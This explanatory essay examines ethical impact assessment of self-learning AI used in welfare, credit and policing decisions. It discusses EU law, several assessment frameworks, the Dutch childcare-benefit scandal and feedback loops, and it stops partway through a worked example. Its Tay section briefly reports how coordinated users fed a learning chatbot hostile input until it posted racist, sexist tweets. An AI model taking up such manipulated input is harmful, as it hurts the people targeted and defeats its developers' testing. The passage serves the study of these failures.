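# Ethical impact assessment of self-learning AI systems that strongly affect people's lives

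## Self-learning systems, significant effects and the purpose of an ethical assessment

An ethical impact assessment systematically examines whom a system may benefit or harm, whether its use is justified, and what the organisations behind it must do about the harms. Public bodies and companies use such assessments for AI systems that help decide matters like welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical care. Some of these systems are self-learning, meaning that their behaviour changes after launch because they learn from new data, whether or not a person approves each change. An assessment made before launch may therefore no longer describe the system in use.

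ECP, a Dutch platform of companies and public bodies, gave an early statement of the purpose of an ethical assessment in its *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2018). Its working group wanted organisations to set their own ethical limits for the AI they use, because organisations that don't state those limits easily leave the choice to the system's designers. The group also accepted that an assessment may rule out a self-learning system. Public bodies sometimes cannot use one because citizens have a right to a government decision explained in clear language.

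### A benefits office that retrains every month

A hypothetical city office pays housing benefit to 20,000 households. It cannot investigate them all, so it has bought a system that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain a mistake or a false statement. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The claimants are the affected persons, because the system makes predictions about them even though they never use it.

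The system gives each household a score from 0 to 100 based on its file, which contains its declared income, size, rent, changes of address, late forms and any earlier investigations. Every month the office investigates the 200 claims with the highest scores. An investigator asks for bank statements, sometimes visits the home, and records whether they found an irregularity. At the end of the month the system retrains on these records, and the new version scores the next month's claims. It gets no findings from the other 19,800 households, so each version learns from cases that earlier versions picked, which creates a feedback loop.

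Suppose investigators find an irregularity in 50 of the 200 flagged claims. The other 150 households did nothing wrong, but the office also suspends their payments during the investigation, which takes about six weeks. A tenant who pays the rent out of the benefit misses one or two benefit payments, has to borrow or falls behind on the rent, and must hand over private bank records to get the money back. The office pays the withheld benefit at the end, but by then the landlord may have given notice.

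### Locked systems, retraining and continuous learning

This example follows one file through three versions of this office. The file is for a family of four that has moved twice in a year, and its score of 62 is a little below the level at which investigations start.

If the system is locked, the same file gets the same score until someone deliberately replaces or updates the software. The family scores 62 in January and 62 in June. With periodic retraining, which the office uses, the score stays at 62 throughout January but may jump to 75 in February, even though the file has not changed. The new version gives more weight to moving because investigators happened to find several irregularities in January among households that moved often. With continuous learning, each new case can alter the system immediately. The family might score 62 at 9 a.m. and 64 at noon because an investigator closed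 another case in between, and two families with identical files could be treated differently on the same day.

Let *f* be the rule that turns a claimant's file *x* into a score *f(x)*. A locked system uses the same *f* for every claimant, while the monthly system uses twelve rules in its first year, *f₁* to *f₁₂*. Assessors who tested the monthly system before launch studied *f₁*, but a claimant flagged in June is scored by *f₆*, which depends on five months of findings that did not exist when the assessors ran their tests.

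A locked system can still become less accurate. If rents rise or the city changes its rules on shared flats, a fixed scoring rule can go wrong more often than it did in testing. Such a change in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, is called drift, and it makes earlier test results unreliable. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out that "frozen" systems, which do not go on learning in operation, can also give erratic results when the training data represent some kinds of case poorly or the model has fitted its training data too closely. They add that some models carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same input can produce two different outputs without any learning. Such a system still counts as locked if its internal state is treated as part of the input.

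Learning in operation creates further problems. A system that learns new patterns can suddenly lose what it had learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Copies of the same product can also diverge. Two cities that buy the same benefits software on the same day may be running noticeably different systems a year later because their investigators found different things. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, were sceptical for these reasons. Certification approves a particular version of a system, so they expected regulators to keep learning out of products whose certified behaviour it could change, especially where people might be physically hurt. They were writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act and thinking mainly of robots and vehicles. Software that scores benefit claims doesn't cause collisions, so there is less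 pressure to stop it learning.

### Learning is not autonomy

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between the ability to learn and the ability to act alone, which people often confuse. It defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), autonomy is a necessary condition and means some independence from human involvement. Adaptiveness means self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change during use, so that it may give different results for the same inputs. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a locked system, which does not learn during use, can still be an AI system in law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses similar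 terms in its own definition and also treats autonomy and adaptiveness as two properties that vary between systems. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A system can be autonomous, self-learning, both or neither. A bank's fixed scoring model that rejects online loan applications without an employee's involvement is autonomous but does not learn. The benefits system learns every month but never acts alone, since investigators decide what each case amounts to. Autonomy affects who can catch a mistake before it reaches someone, while learning affects whether last year's tests still apply to the current system.

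The terms are less settled than the legal text suggests. In some technical writing, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, "self-learning" means finding patterns in data without human supervision, which can happen entirely before launch. The Act's own wording is also open to doubt. "While in use" fits continuous learning well, but it is less clear whether it fits a system that retrains offline and returns as a new version on the first of the month. The European Commission does not mention retraining in batches in its two paragraphs on adaptiveness, so a lawyer may need to settle the point. The distinction makes no difference to the family that moved twice, whose score changed either way, and both kinds of system count as self-learning in an ethical assessment.

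### What counts as a significant effect

In Europe, the usual test of whether a consequence is serious comes from data protection law. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

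A legal effect changes what someone can claim or do under the law, as when a person is refused a housing benefit or entry to a country. Standard examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment in which no human takes part. Decisions about access to health care and university places also count, but an advertisement for a clothes shop normally does not. Doubtful cases depend on how far the decision alters a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. They also depend on the person's situation, since a lower credit limit may merely inconvenience one customer but leave another unable to pay an electricity bill.

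An organisation may still take such decisions by machine if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR combines a test of severity with a test of automation, but only the severity test helps define a significant effect. Suppose an official at a benefits office signs each letter that suspends a payment. If the official signs whatever the system produces, the decision is still automated in substance, and the signature does not take it outside Article 22. If the official weighs each file, Article 22 may no longer apply, but a tenant whose file is misread can still lose six weeks of rent money. For an ethical assessment,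 a significant effect is therefore a serious or hard-to-reverse consequence for a person's legal position, health, income, liberty or opportunities, whether a person or a system made the decision.

Article 22 itself may change. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a Council of the EU working paper from April 2026, describes a compromise text that would keep the prohibition with its limited exemptions and clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have taken it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform in October 2026. White reported that talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and Rijo noted on 25 October that none of the package was yet law (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*,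 2026).

### Why the combination needs more

Learning and significant effect each make an assessment harder, but for different reasons.

| | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Locked system | A spelling checker. Ordinary testing before each release is enough. | A fixed credit-scoring model. It needs a full assessment before launch, another whenever someone replaces it, and checks for drift. |
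| Self-learning system | A music service that adapts to each listener. Monitoring is enough, since a bad suggestion costs one skipped song. | The benefits office. It needs a full assessment before launch, limits on what retraining may change, and a rule for when to assess again. |

The credit model can do as much damage as the benefits system, but assessors can study the same model that will refuse applicants. The music service changes faster than the benefits system, but listeners notice a poor choice and move on. Tenants cannot simply move on when the benefits system suspends a payment, and the assessors never examined the version that flagged them.

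Monthly retraining is meant to improve the system, and a later version will often harm fewer people than the one that passed the assessment. Despite their doubts, Fernández Llorca and colleagues call learning crucial for systems in changing environments, and a locked benefits system would keep applying last year's patterns to this year's tenants. But an improvement in the total can hide a loss for some. Suppose that wrong flags fall from 150 a month to 140, while those on families who recently moved rise from 30 to 60. The risk to these families has doubled without anyone deciding that it should. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question about who is harmed by the office's mistakes, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

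The organisation can also restrict the learning itself. ECP suggested, among other measures, forbidding a system to learn while it performs its tasks and confining its actions to boundaries the organisation sets. The benefits office could, for example, let retraining adjust the weight of late forms but not of changes of address. It would probably catch fewer irregularities that way, and the assessment is the place to discuss whether the restriction is worth that loss.

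### Neighbouring procedures, and three questions

Several other procedures overlap with an ethical impact assessment. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, to identify the risks to people's rights and freedoms and decide how to limit them. In a conformity assessment, a provider, sometimes with an outside body, checks that a product meets the legal requirements for putting it on the market. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An auditor compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria, usually once the system is running. In research ethics review, a committee decides whether a study involving people may go ahead, and on what terms.

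The benefits office could pass all of these and still have no good answer to a tenant who asks why honest claimants should go without rent money so that the city can recover overpayments. An ethical impact assessment adds this question of justification. The most similar legal procedure is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which measures possible harm against legally protected rights. The AI Act requires it of certain deployers. Under the July 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a deployer may refer in its fundamental rights assessment to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

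Any method for assessing self-learning systems has to answer three questions: who assesses, what they examine, and when they do it again.

On the first point, ECP gave the task to the deployer and asked the provider to supply whatever the deployer needs to take responsibility. This is reasonable, since the city, not the software company, chose to suspend payments during investigations. But the city's staff cannot inspect the retraining without the company's help, and they have an interest in a favourable result. Tenants also know better than the staff or the company how six weeks without the money affects a household.

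The assessors could examine only January's version, or they could also examine the process that produces every later one. That would mean checking which findings go into the retraining, how far a score may move in a month, and who has the power to stop a new version.

When to reassess depends partly on how much work it takes. ECP admitted that its assessment is a lot of work, although organisations can reuse parts of it, and a city office is unlikely to complete the whole assessment every month. The office needs a reassessment trigger, meaning an event, a date or a measured threshold that obliges it to assess the system again. For the benefits office, that might be a change in housing law, the end of each year, or a month with more than 40 wrong flags on recently moved families.

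## The first ethical assessments for AI, 2011 to 2019

Ethical impact assessment of information technology grew out of older procedures for judging effects on the environment and on privacy. In *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, Wright (2010) pointed out that methods existed for assessing environmental effects, privacy and new policies, but not ethics. Wright combined parts of these methods into a procedure for anyone planning a new technology, service or policy. The article, printed in 2011, covers information technology in general, not AI in particular.

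Environmental assessment contributed the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists can say how large it is, provided they review their measures when new data arrive. Technology assessment, which advises parliaments on the consequences of new inventions, contributed the idea of an early warning. Wright agreed with the ethicists Skorupinski and Ott that nobody can give such a warning without judging what is undesirable, so an assessor is never neutral. The final stage of review and audit came from a manual on privacy impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator.

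Wright used questions instead of rules because the same practice can be acceptable in one setting and wrong in another. The questions follow four principles from the medical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Wright added privacy as a separate heading. The benefits office would have to state, for instance, whether some people bear greater risks than others, and what redress people have if it treats them unfairly, as when honest households lose their payments during an investigation.

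The procedure starts with a briefing paper in which the organisation describes the technology, the ethical issues it foresees, who will benefit and who may bear the consequences. The organisation then invites the people concerned, including the public, to discuss these issues with a neutral facilitator. Participants should have equal access to information and to independent experts. The facilitator looks for agreement but includes dissenting views in a report, which the organisation publishes unless it has legitimate commercial or security reasons not to. An independent evaluator reviews the process, and an audit checks how far the organisation has followed the recommendations.

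Wright left the final decision with the organisation, not the participants, though it may have to explain itself if it goes against the participants' ethical views. If the organisation intends to proceed whatever they conclude, it should say so at the start and accept the damage to its credibility.

One of Wright's examples is Google Buzz, a social network launched in February 2010. Google automatically connected Gmail users with the people they e-mailed, which could expose a patient's doctor or a whistle-blower. It had to change the service within days. Wright thought an ethical assessment might have spared Google the criticism. That is plausible, but while the case shows that Google needed some kind of check, it doesn't show that an ethical assessment would have worked.

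Wright recommended assessing early, while changes are still cheap, and repeating the assessment if new information changes the basis of the recommendations. For a complex technology, the assessment might have to be continuous or start again several times. This rule suits a self-learning system in principle, but it is hard to apply. The benefits office gets new information every month, when its investigators report their findings. Wright didn't specify how to decide whether such findings are important enough to require a new assessment, so the office could justify reassessing every month or not at all.

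### A European pre-standard

SATORI, an EU-funded research project, turned this kind of assessment into a more detailed procedure. The project had 17 partners from 13 countries and ran from January 2014 to September 2017, according to *Periodic Report Summary 3* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the procedure in *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), which Wright helped develop. Interested parties agreed on the text in a workshop, and CEN says it is not an official standard. CEN confirmed the document in June 2023, so it is still current.

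The procedure has six steps, beginning with a short threshold questionnaire. The project team rates nine possible problems from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, including harm to people's rights, social equality and well-being. If the team finds no ethical issues, an independent body should check that result. This is a sensible precaution, because wrongly finding no issues would end the assessment early.

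If there are issues, the team writes a plan whose scale depends on how many ethically significant uses the project has and how serious the risks are. A small assessment covers one or two uses with at least one mild risk, and a part-time assistant can lead it, mostly through desk work. A large one covers five or more uses with at least one serious risk. It needs a full-time leader, either a senior member of the project or an outside consultant, and the people affected must take part. A project with a single but very dangerous use fits none of these categories.

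CEN suggests spending 1 to 10 per cent of a project's budget on the assessment and never more than 20 per cent. If the benefits system cost €300,000 to develop, the assessment would get €3,000 to €30,000. The project would probably count as large, because the system affects claimants' rights, privacy, income and well-being and a public body could misuse it. But €30,000 would not pay a senior full-time leader for long. An independent reviewer can send the plan back for changes, or reject it if the project is too small for the assessment it needs or if some impacts are too severe for the team's resources.

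In the third step the team identifies possible impacts. It reads about similar projects, consults experts and, in larger assessments, convenes citizens' panels or writes scenarios of future use. The team then evaluates how likely and how important the impacts are, and looks for conflicts between values. CEN offers rules of thumb for resolving them. Fundamental values take precedence over others, for example, and if two fundamental values conflict, the team should choose the action that compromises them least. The team can also try to remove the conflict by redesigning the situation. The benefits office could do this by continuing to pay the rent money during an investigation and recovering any overpayment afterwards.

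In the last two steps, the team proposes remedies and an outside assessor reviews and audits the work. The assessor's opinion on whether the assessment should continue can be binding, for instance in a publicly funded project.

CEN designed this process for research and innovation projects, which end. If the technology is new or the risks are changing, the funder and the team can agree to repeat the threshold questionnaire periodically, but only during the project. For the benefits system, the final review could therefore take place just as the software starts learning from real claimants.

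### The Dutch assessment, step by step

ECP addressed its 2018 assessment mainly to organisations that want to use AI in their own work, although developers can use it too. The assessment is voluntary. ECP described it as a form of self-regulation and a support for organisations, not as a way of measuring how well they use AI. Its working group, whose members came from universities, companies, a ministry and a law firm, set out eight steps:

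1. Use screening questions to decide whether an assessment is worthwhile.
2. Describe the system, its goal, its data and the people who have a part in it.
3. Describe the benefits for the organisation, for individuals and for society.
4. Examine whether the goal, and the way of reaching it, are ethically and legally justifiable.
5. Examine whether the system is reliable, safe and transparent.
6. Weigh the benefits against the risks and decide whether to use the system.
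7. Write down the answers and the reasons for the decision.
8. Assess the system again periodically.

The screening has seven questions. The organisation states whether the AI will enter a new social domain, use a new form of technology, have a high degree of autonomy or work in a complex environment. It also states whether the AI will use sensitive personal data, make decisions with a serious impact or legal consequences, or make complex decisions. An assessment is a good idea if any answer is "yes", and ECP highly recommends one if several are.

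None of the seven questions is about learning, so a benefits office with a locked system would give the same answers as one that retrains its system every month. Both should answer "yes" on complex decisions, because ECP counts estimating probabilities from people's profiles as complex. Either office might try to answer "no" on serious impact, because ECP's explanation of that question refers to decisions made without human intervention, and at both offices an investigator examines every flagged claim.

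The worksheet at the back of the document has two more questions, on whether the subject is socially sensitive and whether people can still fully understand the results. The second would cover some self-learning systems, but only because they are opaque. The omission may have arisen because ECP built the document on its own 2006 guidelines, which dealt with the legal side of autonomous systems.

ECP did write in its introduction that a self-learning system must be able to make mistakes, and that it may carry out tasks in new ways that people can neither understand nor predict. In the benefits office, the mistakes the system learns from are investigations of honest tenants. If it never flagged an honest tenant, it would get no examples of files that look suspicious but are in order. The city therefore has to decide how many honest tenants may be investigated so that the system can learn, and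 whether it can reduce the burden on them.

ECP gave the option of forbidding a system to learn while it performs its tasks. This would rule out continuous learning, but not necessarily the office's monthly retraining, which takes place after the month's investigations. It would also guarantee a pause between versions in which somebody could test the new one. ECP did not explicitly ask for such a test, but in step 5 it warned that a system should not suddenly treat comparable cases in completely different ways, and that assessors must remember that a learning system's actions can change over time.

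The score of the family that moved twice, for example, jumped although its file had not changed. ECP let the organisation say whether such a jump is acceptable. The office could do this in step 2, where it has to state its margin of error, by setting a limit on how much a score may change when the file has not.

The organisation also chooses the moral standard. ECP described several ethical "lenses", such as judging an action by its results or by whether it respects certain duties. An official who looks only at results might accept 150 needless suspensions a month if the other 50 investigations recover enough money. Someone who starts from duties could reply that the office may not withhold a family's rent money before it has established any irregularity. ECP asked organisations to disclose their lens and discuss it with outsiders, which helps critics challenge the decision but does not give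 them the power to change it.

Step 6 contains a more demanding test, in which the organisation must show that the system is proportionate to its goal and that no less drastic means would achieve the same thing. The benefits office would struggle to explain why it must suspend payments before an investigator has opened the file. The organisation must also justify any remaining risk and say how it will repair the damage.

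For the final step, ECP recommended a fixed interval, such as a year, and a list of events that should prompt an earlier reassessment. Its examples are a new purpose, a change in how much the system may decide, a new data source, and the alteration or loss of an existing source. ECP considered it especially important to follow how a learning system develops and influences its surroundings. But monthly retraining matches none of these examples, because the purpose stays the same, the investigators still decide, and the new findings come from the same source as the old ones. Under a broader rule in the worksheet, the organisation evaluates the system after any change to the application. If every retraining counts as a change, the office must evaluate the system twelve times a year.

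### A repeat after launch

Leslie (2019) wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, at the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute in London. The guide made reassessment a routine part of a project by including a stakeholder impact assessment that the project team repeats after launch. In this assessment, the team examines how a system may affect individuals and communities.

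Like Wright, Leslie drew on the principles of medical ethics and combined them with human rights. The resulting values are respect for individual dignity, connection between people, care for their well-being and protection of the public interest. They are used to decide whether a project is ethically permissible at all. Leslie also wanted the effort to match the stakes, so a team building a spam filter would have much less to do than one building a cancer detection system.

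Repeating the assessment after launch matters most for self-learning systems, because the team can then compare its predictions with what happened to people. But Leslie was optimistic about learning, and wrote that AI systems "organically improve" as they gain access to more data. The feedback loop in the benefits office could prevent such improvement. If an early version wrongly ignores one type of claim, the office will hardly ever investigate such claims, and later versions will have little chance to correct the error. Leslie's warning elsewhere in the guide, that unrepresentative data can lead to discrimination, fits the benefits office better.

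### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

Canada's federal government made assessment compulsory and attached a numerical score to it. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that oversees how federal departments are run. It requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into production. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Government of Canada.

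The directive does not bind cities, so suppose that a Canadian federal department runs the housing benefit scheme. An investigator's involvement would not exempt the scheme. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even if an official makes the final decision. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision.

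The department answers an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it can describe the system as built. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, *R*, of at most 169 points. The answers about consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy give a mitigation score, *M*, of at most 77.

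If *M* is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the final score *S* equals *R*. If it reaches 80 per cent, the tool deducts 15 per cent of the raw score:

*S* = *R* if *M* < 61.6

*S* = 0.85 × *R* if *M* ≥ 61.6

The deduction is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no credit for them, while one with 62 gets the same credit as a department with all 77. The tool then converts *S* into a percentage of 169 and assigns one of four levels:

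| Level | Impact | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0 to 25 |
| II | Moderate | 26 to 50 |
| III | High | 51 to 75 |
| IV | Very high | 76 to 100 |

At every level, the department must publish the assessment, consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. Projects at Levels II, III and IV must also undergo peer review, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains, and the kind of review depends on the level. Higher levels also require more human involvement. In the directive's original 2019 wording, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision.

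A few points can therefore determine whether a system needs peer review. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a department assessed a machine-learning system for managing work on employment insurance claims. The system received 30 points, which is 24 per cent of the 126 available in the 2024 version of the tool. It was rated Level I and so needed no peer review. Three more points would have put it in Level II, where outside experts would have had to examine it.

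### Scoring the benefits office

The department's answers would put the benefits system well above the lowest level. The tool's question about the type of decision has a category for social assistance, which lists housing benefits as an example. The system uses people's personal information to assess them, and its training records cover only households that somebody chose to investigate. Losing the payments can do serious economic harm, and a debt or the loss of a tenancy may last much longer than the six-week investigation.

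The calculation below uses the tool's real maximums and formula, but the scores for each area are assumptions. The "locked" column is for a version of the system that does not change. The next column adds three points because the system retrains every month. The last column gives the algorithm area all 15 points, as if learning had produced the worst possible answer to every question in that area.

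| Area | Maximum | Locked | Retrains monthly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Raw score | 169 | 96 | 99 | 106 |
| Percentage and level | | 56.8 (III) | 58.6 (III) | 62.7 (III) |
| After the 15% deduction | | 48.3 (II) | 49.8 (II) | 53.3 (III) |

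Without the deduction, learning does not change the level, even at the upper limit. This result depends little on the assumed scores, because the algorithm area, which includes several questions besides those on learning, accounts for at most 15 of 169 points, or 8.9 per cent, while each level spans about 25 per cent. Learning can therefore move a system up a level only if its score is already close to the boundary.

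The mitigation deduction takes about 15 points off the retraining system's score, five times what learning added in the example, and lowers it from Level III to Level II. Under the 2019 wording, that would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify some reduction, but the department can earn the deduction with consultation, privacy and data-quality measures that do little to control what the system learns.

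The tool covers learning directly. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the department states whether the algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve as it is used" and, if so, whether there are mechanisms to monitor the changes. ECP's screening questions cover less. But a yes-or-no answer does not show how far a household's score may change in a month, or who can stop a bad version.

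The algorithm area used to be even smaller, with two questions worth 6 of 126 points (less than 5 per cent) in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 edition of the tool. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes a June 2025 update that added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The area now has nine questions.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question, which makes an accurate score less likely for a self-learning system. Before launch, the department cannot know how later versions will treat families who have moved recently. Where the questionnaire has no separate option for uncertainty, this uncertainty counts as low risk. A cautious assessor would choose the highest plausible score until the department has evidence.

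### When Canada requires another assessment

Departments must review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat lets them choose the interval but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV. These examples do not include systems that learn, although the Secretariat says the interval can depend on the nature of the system.

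Retraining alone will rarely require a new assessment. A system from before April 2020 comes under the directive when it is significantly modified. The Government of Canada lists modifications that count as significant, such as better analytical capabilities or a different group of clients. It excludes maintenance, security patches and retraining that does not significantly affect how the model works. Newer systems need an updated assessment after significant modifications, and a department would probably use the same criteria for them.

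Each monthly retraining of the benefits system could look minor by this standard. The software still reads the same kinds of information, ranks the same claimants and sends the results to the same investigators, but wrong flags on families who recently moved might double. The department's monitoring should detect this if it counts errors separately for those families. The department would then have to decide whether the system's functionality had changed, and the guidance doesn't specify how many wrong flags would count as a change.

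## How feedback loops undid checks made before launch, 2016 to 2020

A self-learning system can become harmful after launch even if its developer tested it properly. This happened within a day to a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. A Dutch benefits agency ran a similar risk for more than six years, and the people concerned had far more at stake.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked like a young American woman, on Twitter. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

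Within hours Tay was repeating racially charged remarks and then producing its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounts. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and took the bot offline within a day. Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The racist, sexist and xenophobic messages harmed the people who read them or were their targets, but nobody lost an income or a legal right.

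Lee wrote in the apology that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay before launch and studied how varied groups of users got on with it. Those studies may have been sound for their participants, who had no reason to teach the bot slurs. After launch, users supplied the data, some of them in bad faith. Later chatbots trained on user approval also depend on what their users reward. Tay is only partial evidence about learning, though, because a bot can repeat its users' words without learning anything.

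### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a "risk classification model" from April 2013 to November 2019. The model scored claims for childcare benefit, which gave the later scandal its name, and for housing benefit. It worked much like the one in the hypothetical city office. Every month it gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1, and staff examined the highest-scoring claims before the agency paid them. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model as self-learning in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, as did the government in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

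Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explains how the model learned. It compared claims with thousands of examples that staff had judged correct or incorrect. At first these were mostly claims that staff had checked by hand before the model existed. Later the agency added claims that the model had selected and some that the agency had picked at random. Each time the agency retrained the model, the weights of the indicators changed and some indicators dropped out. The regulator obtained eight versions of the resulting scorecard, dated from March 2016 to April 2019, so the retraining took place at intervals of several months. The agency had kept no records of any training before March 2016.

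A new claimant who was selected might wait months for the first payment, while an existing claimant kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. Staff applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could mean having to repay a large sum. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who fell into debt or lost their homes after the authorities wrongly treated them as fraudsters. The people selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality, according to an analysis of about 79,000 of them in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) also reported that low-income claimants received high risk scores.

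Most of the harm in the scandal seems to have come from the benefits agency's strict rules, with the model determining who faced them. The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted about 5,500 officially recognised victims among the more than 80,000 people the model had selected. It found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways, although one of its two comparison groups proved unsuitable.

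According to the same study, staff asked 448 claimants for information in a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, and 221 did not reply in full. Only 71 of those 221 got a reminder. For the rest, staff went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. The ministry also admitted that staff wrongly corrected benefits when the agency had failed to file documents properly. If such cases went back into the training data as incorrect claims, the model learned to select people who don't answer official letters or whose documents the agency had misfiled.

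In 2013 the agency's staff tested whether each indicator was statistically related to incorrect claims. That year the deputy national ombudsman questioned an indicator for whether the claimant was Dutch. After the agency explained it, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. This was a good warning, but acting on it required continued monitoring of the effects. The agency's later evaluations covered the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money recovered. According to Ministerie van Financiën, nobody properly examined the model's purpose and overall output until late 2019. Amnesty International found that the authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before they started using the model. The agency adopted a data protection impact assessment in March 2021, eight months after it had permanently shut the model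 down.

The evidence is mixed on whether the model's learning caused the discrimination. The agency's staff chose the nationality indicator. Retraining then reduced its weight, as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and the agency removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still found that using the indicator until then had been unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty wanted a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights, but a version of the 2013 model that was never retrained would have kept the indicator at its original weight. The ministry could not rule out that the feedback loop had made the model biased, and nobody has been able to reconstruct how much of the over-representation came from training on the model's own selections.

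### Why more data may not correct the error

The theory is clearer than the Dutch evidence. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends police to places where they have previously recorded crime. They modelled a city with two districts and one police officer. The crime record is an urn containing a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

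Even if crime is equally common in both districts, sending more patrols does not reveal this. The share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the software may end up sending the officer to district A 90 per cent of the time by chance.

If the two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime gets every patrol in the very long run. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the officer ends up going only to the second. Because old balls stay in the urn, a gap of one percentage point shifts the balance slowly, and early luck may matter more for years.

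Police also learn of crimes from residents' reports, which do not depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, using crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. When the busiest district was paired with the second busiest, it should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the program's allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at that figure.

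Their correction changes the data, not the software. If the officer goes to district A on 90 per cent of days, the police discard 90 per cent of the records of crimes the officer finds there, and only 10 per cent of those from district B. Equivalently, they can keep every record but give it less weight the more often the officer visits the district. In the simulations, the allocations then fluctuated around the true proportions. The correction assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in one district than in the other, it doesn't help.

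### Two districts in the benefits office

The hypothetical benefits office can produce the same effect faster. Suppose it divides its 200 monthly inspections between two districts of equal size and picks households at random within each. In the first district 12 per cent of claims contain an irregularity, and in the second 10 per cent. The office begins with 100 inspections in each district, then splits each later month's inspections in proportion to the irregularities found in each district the month before.

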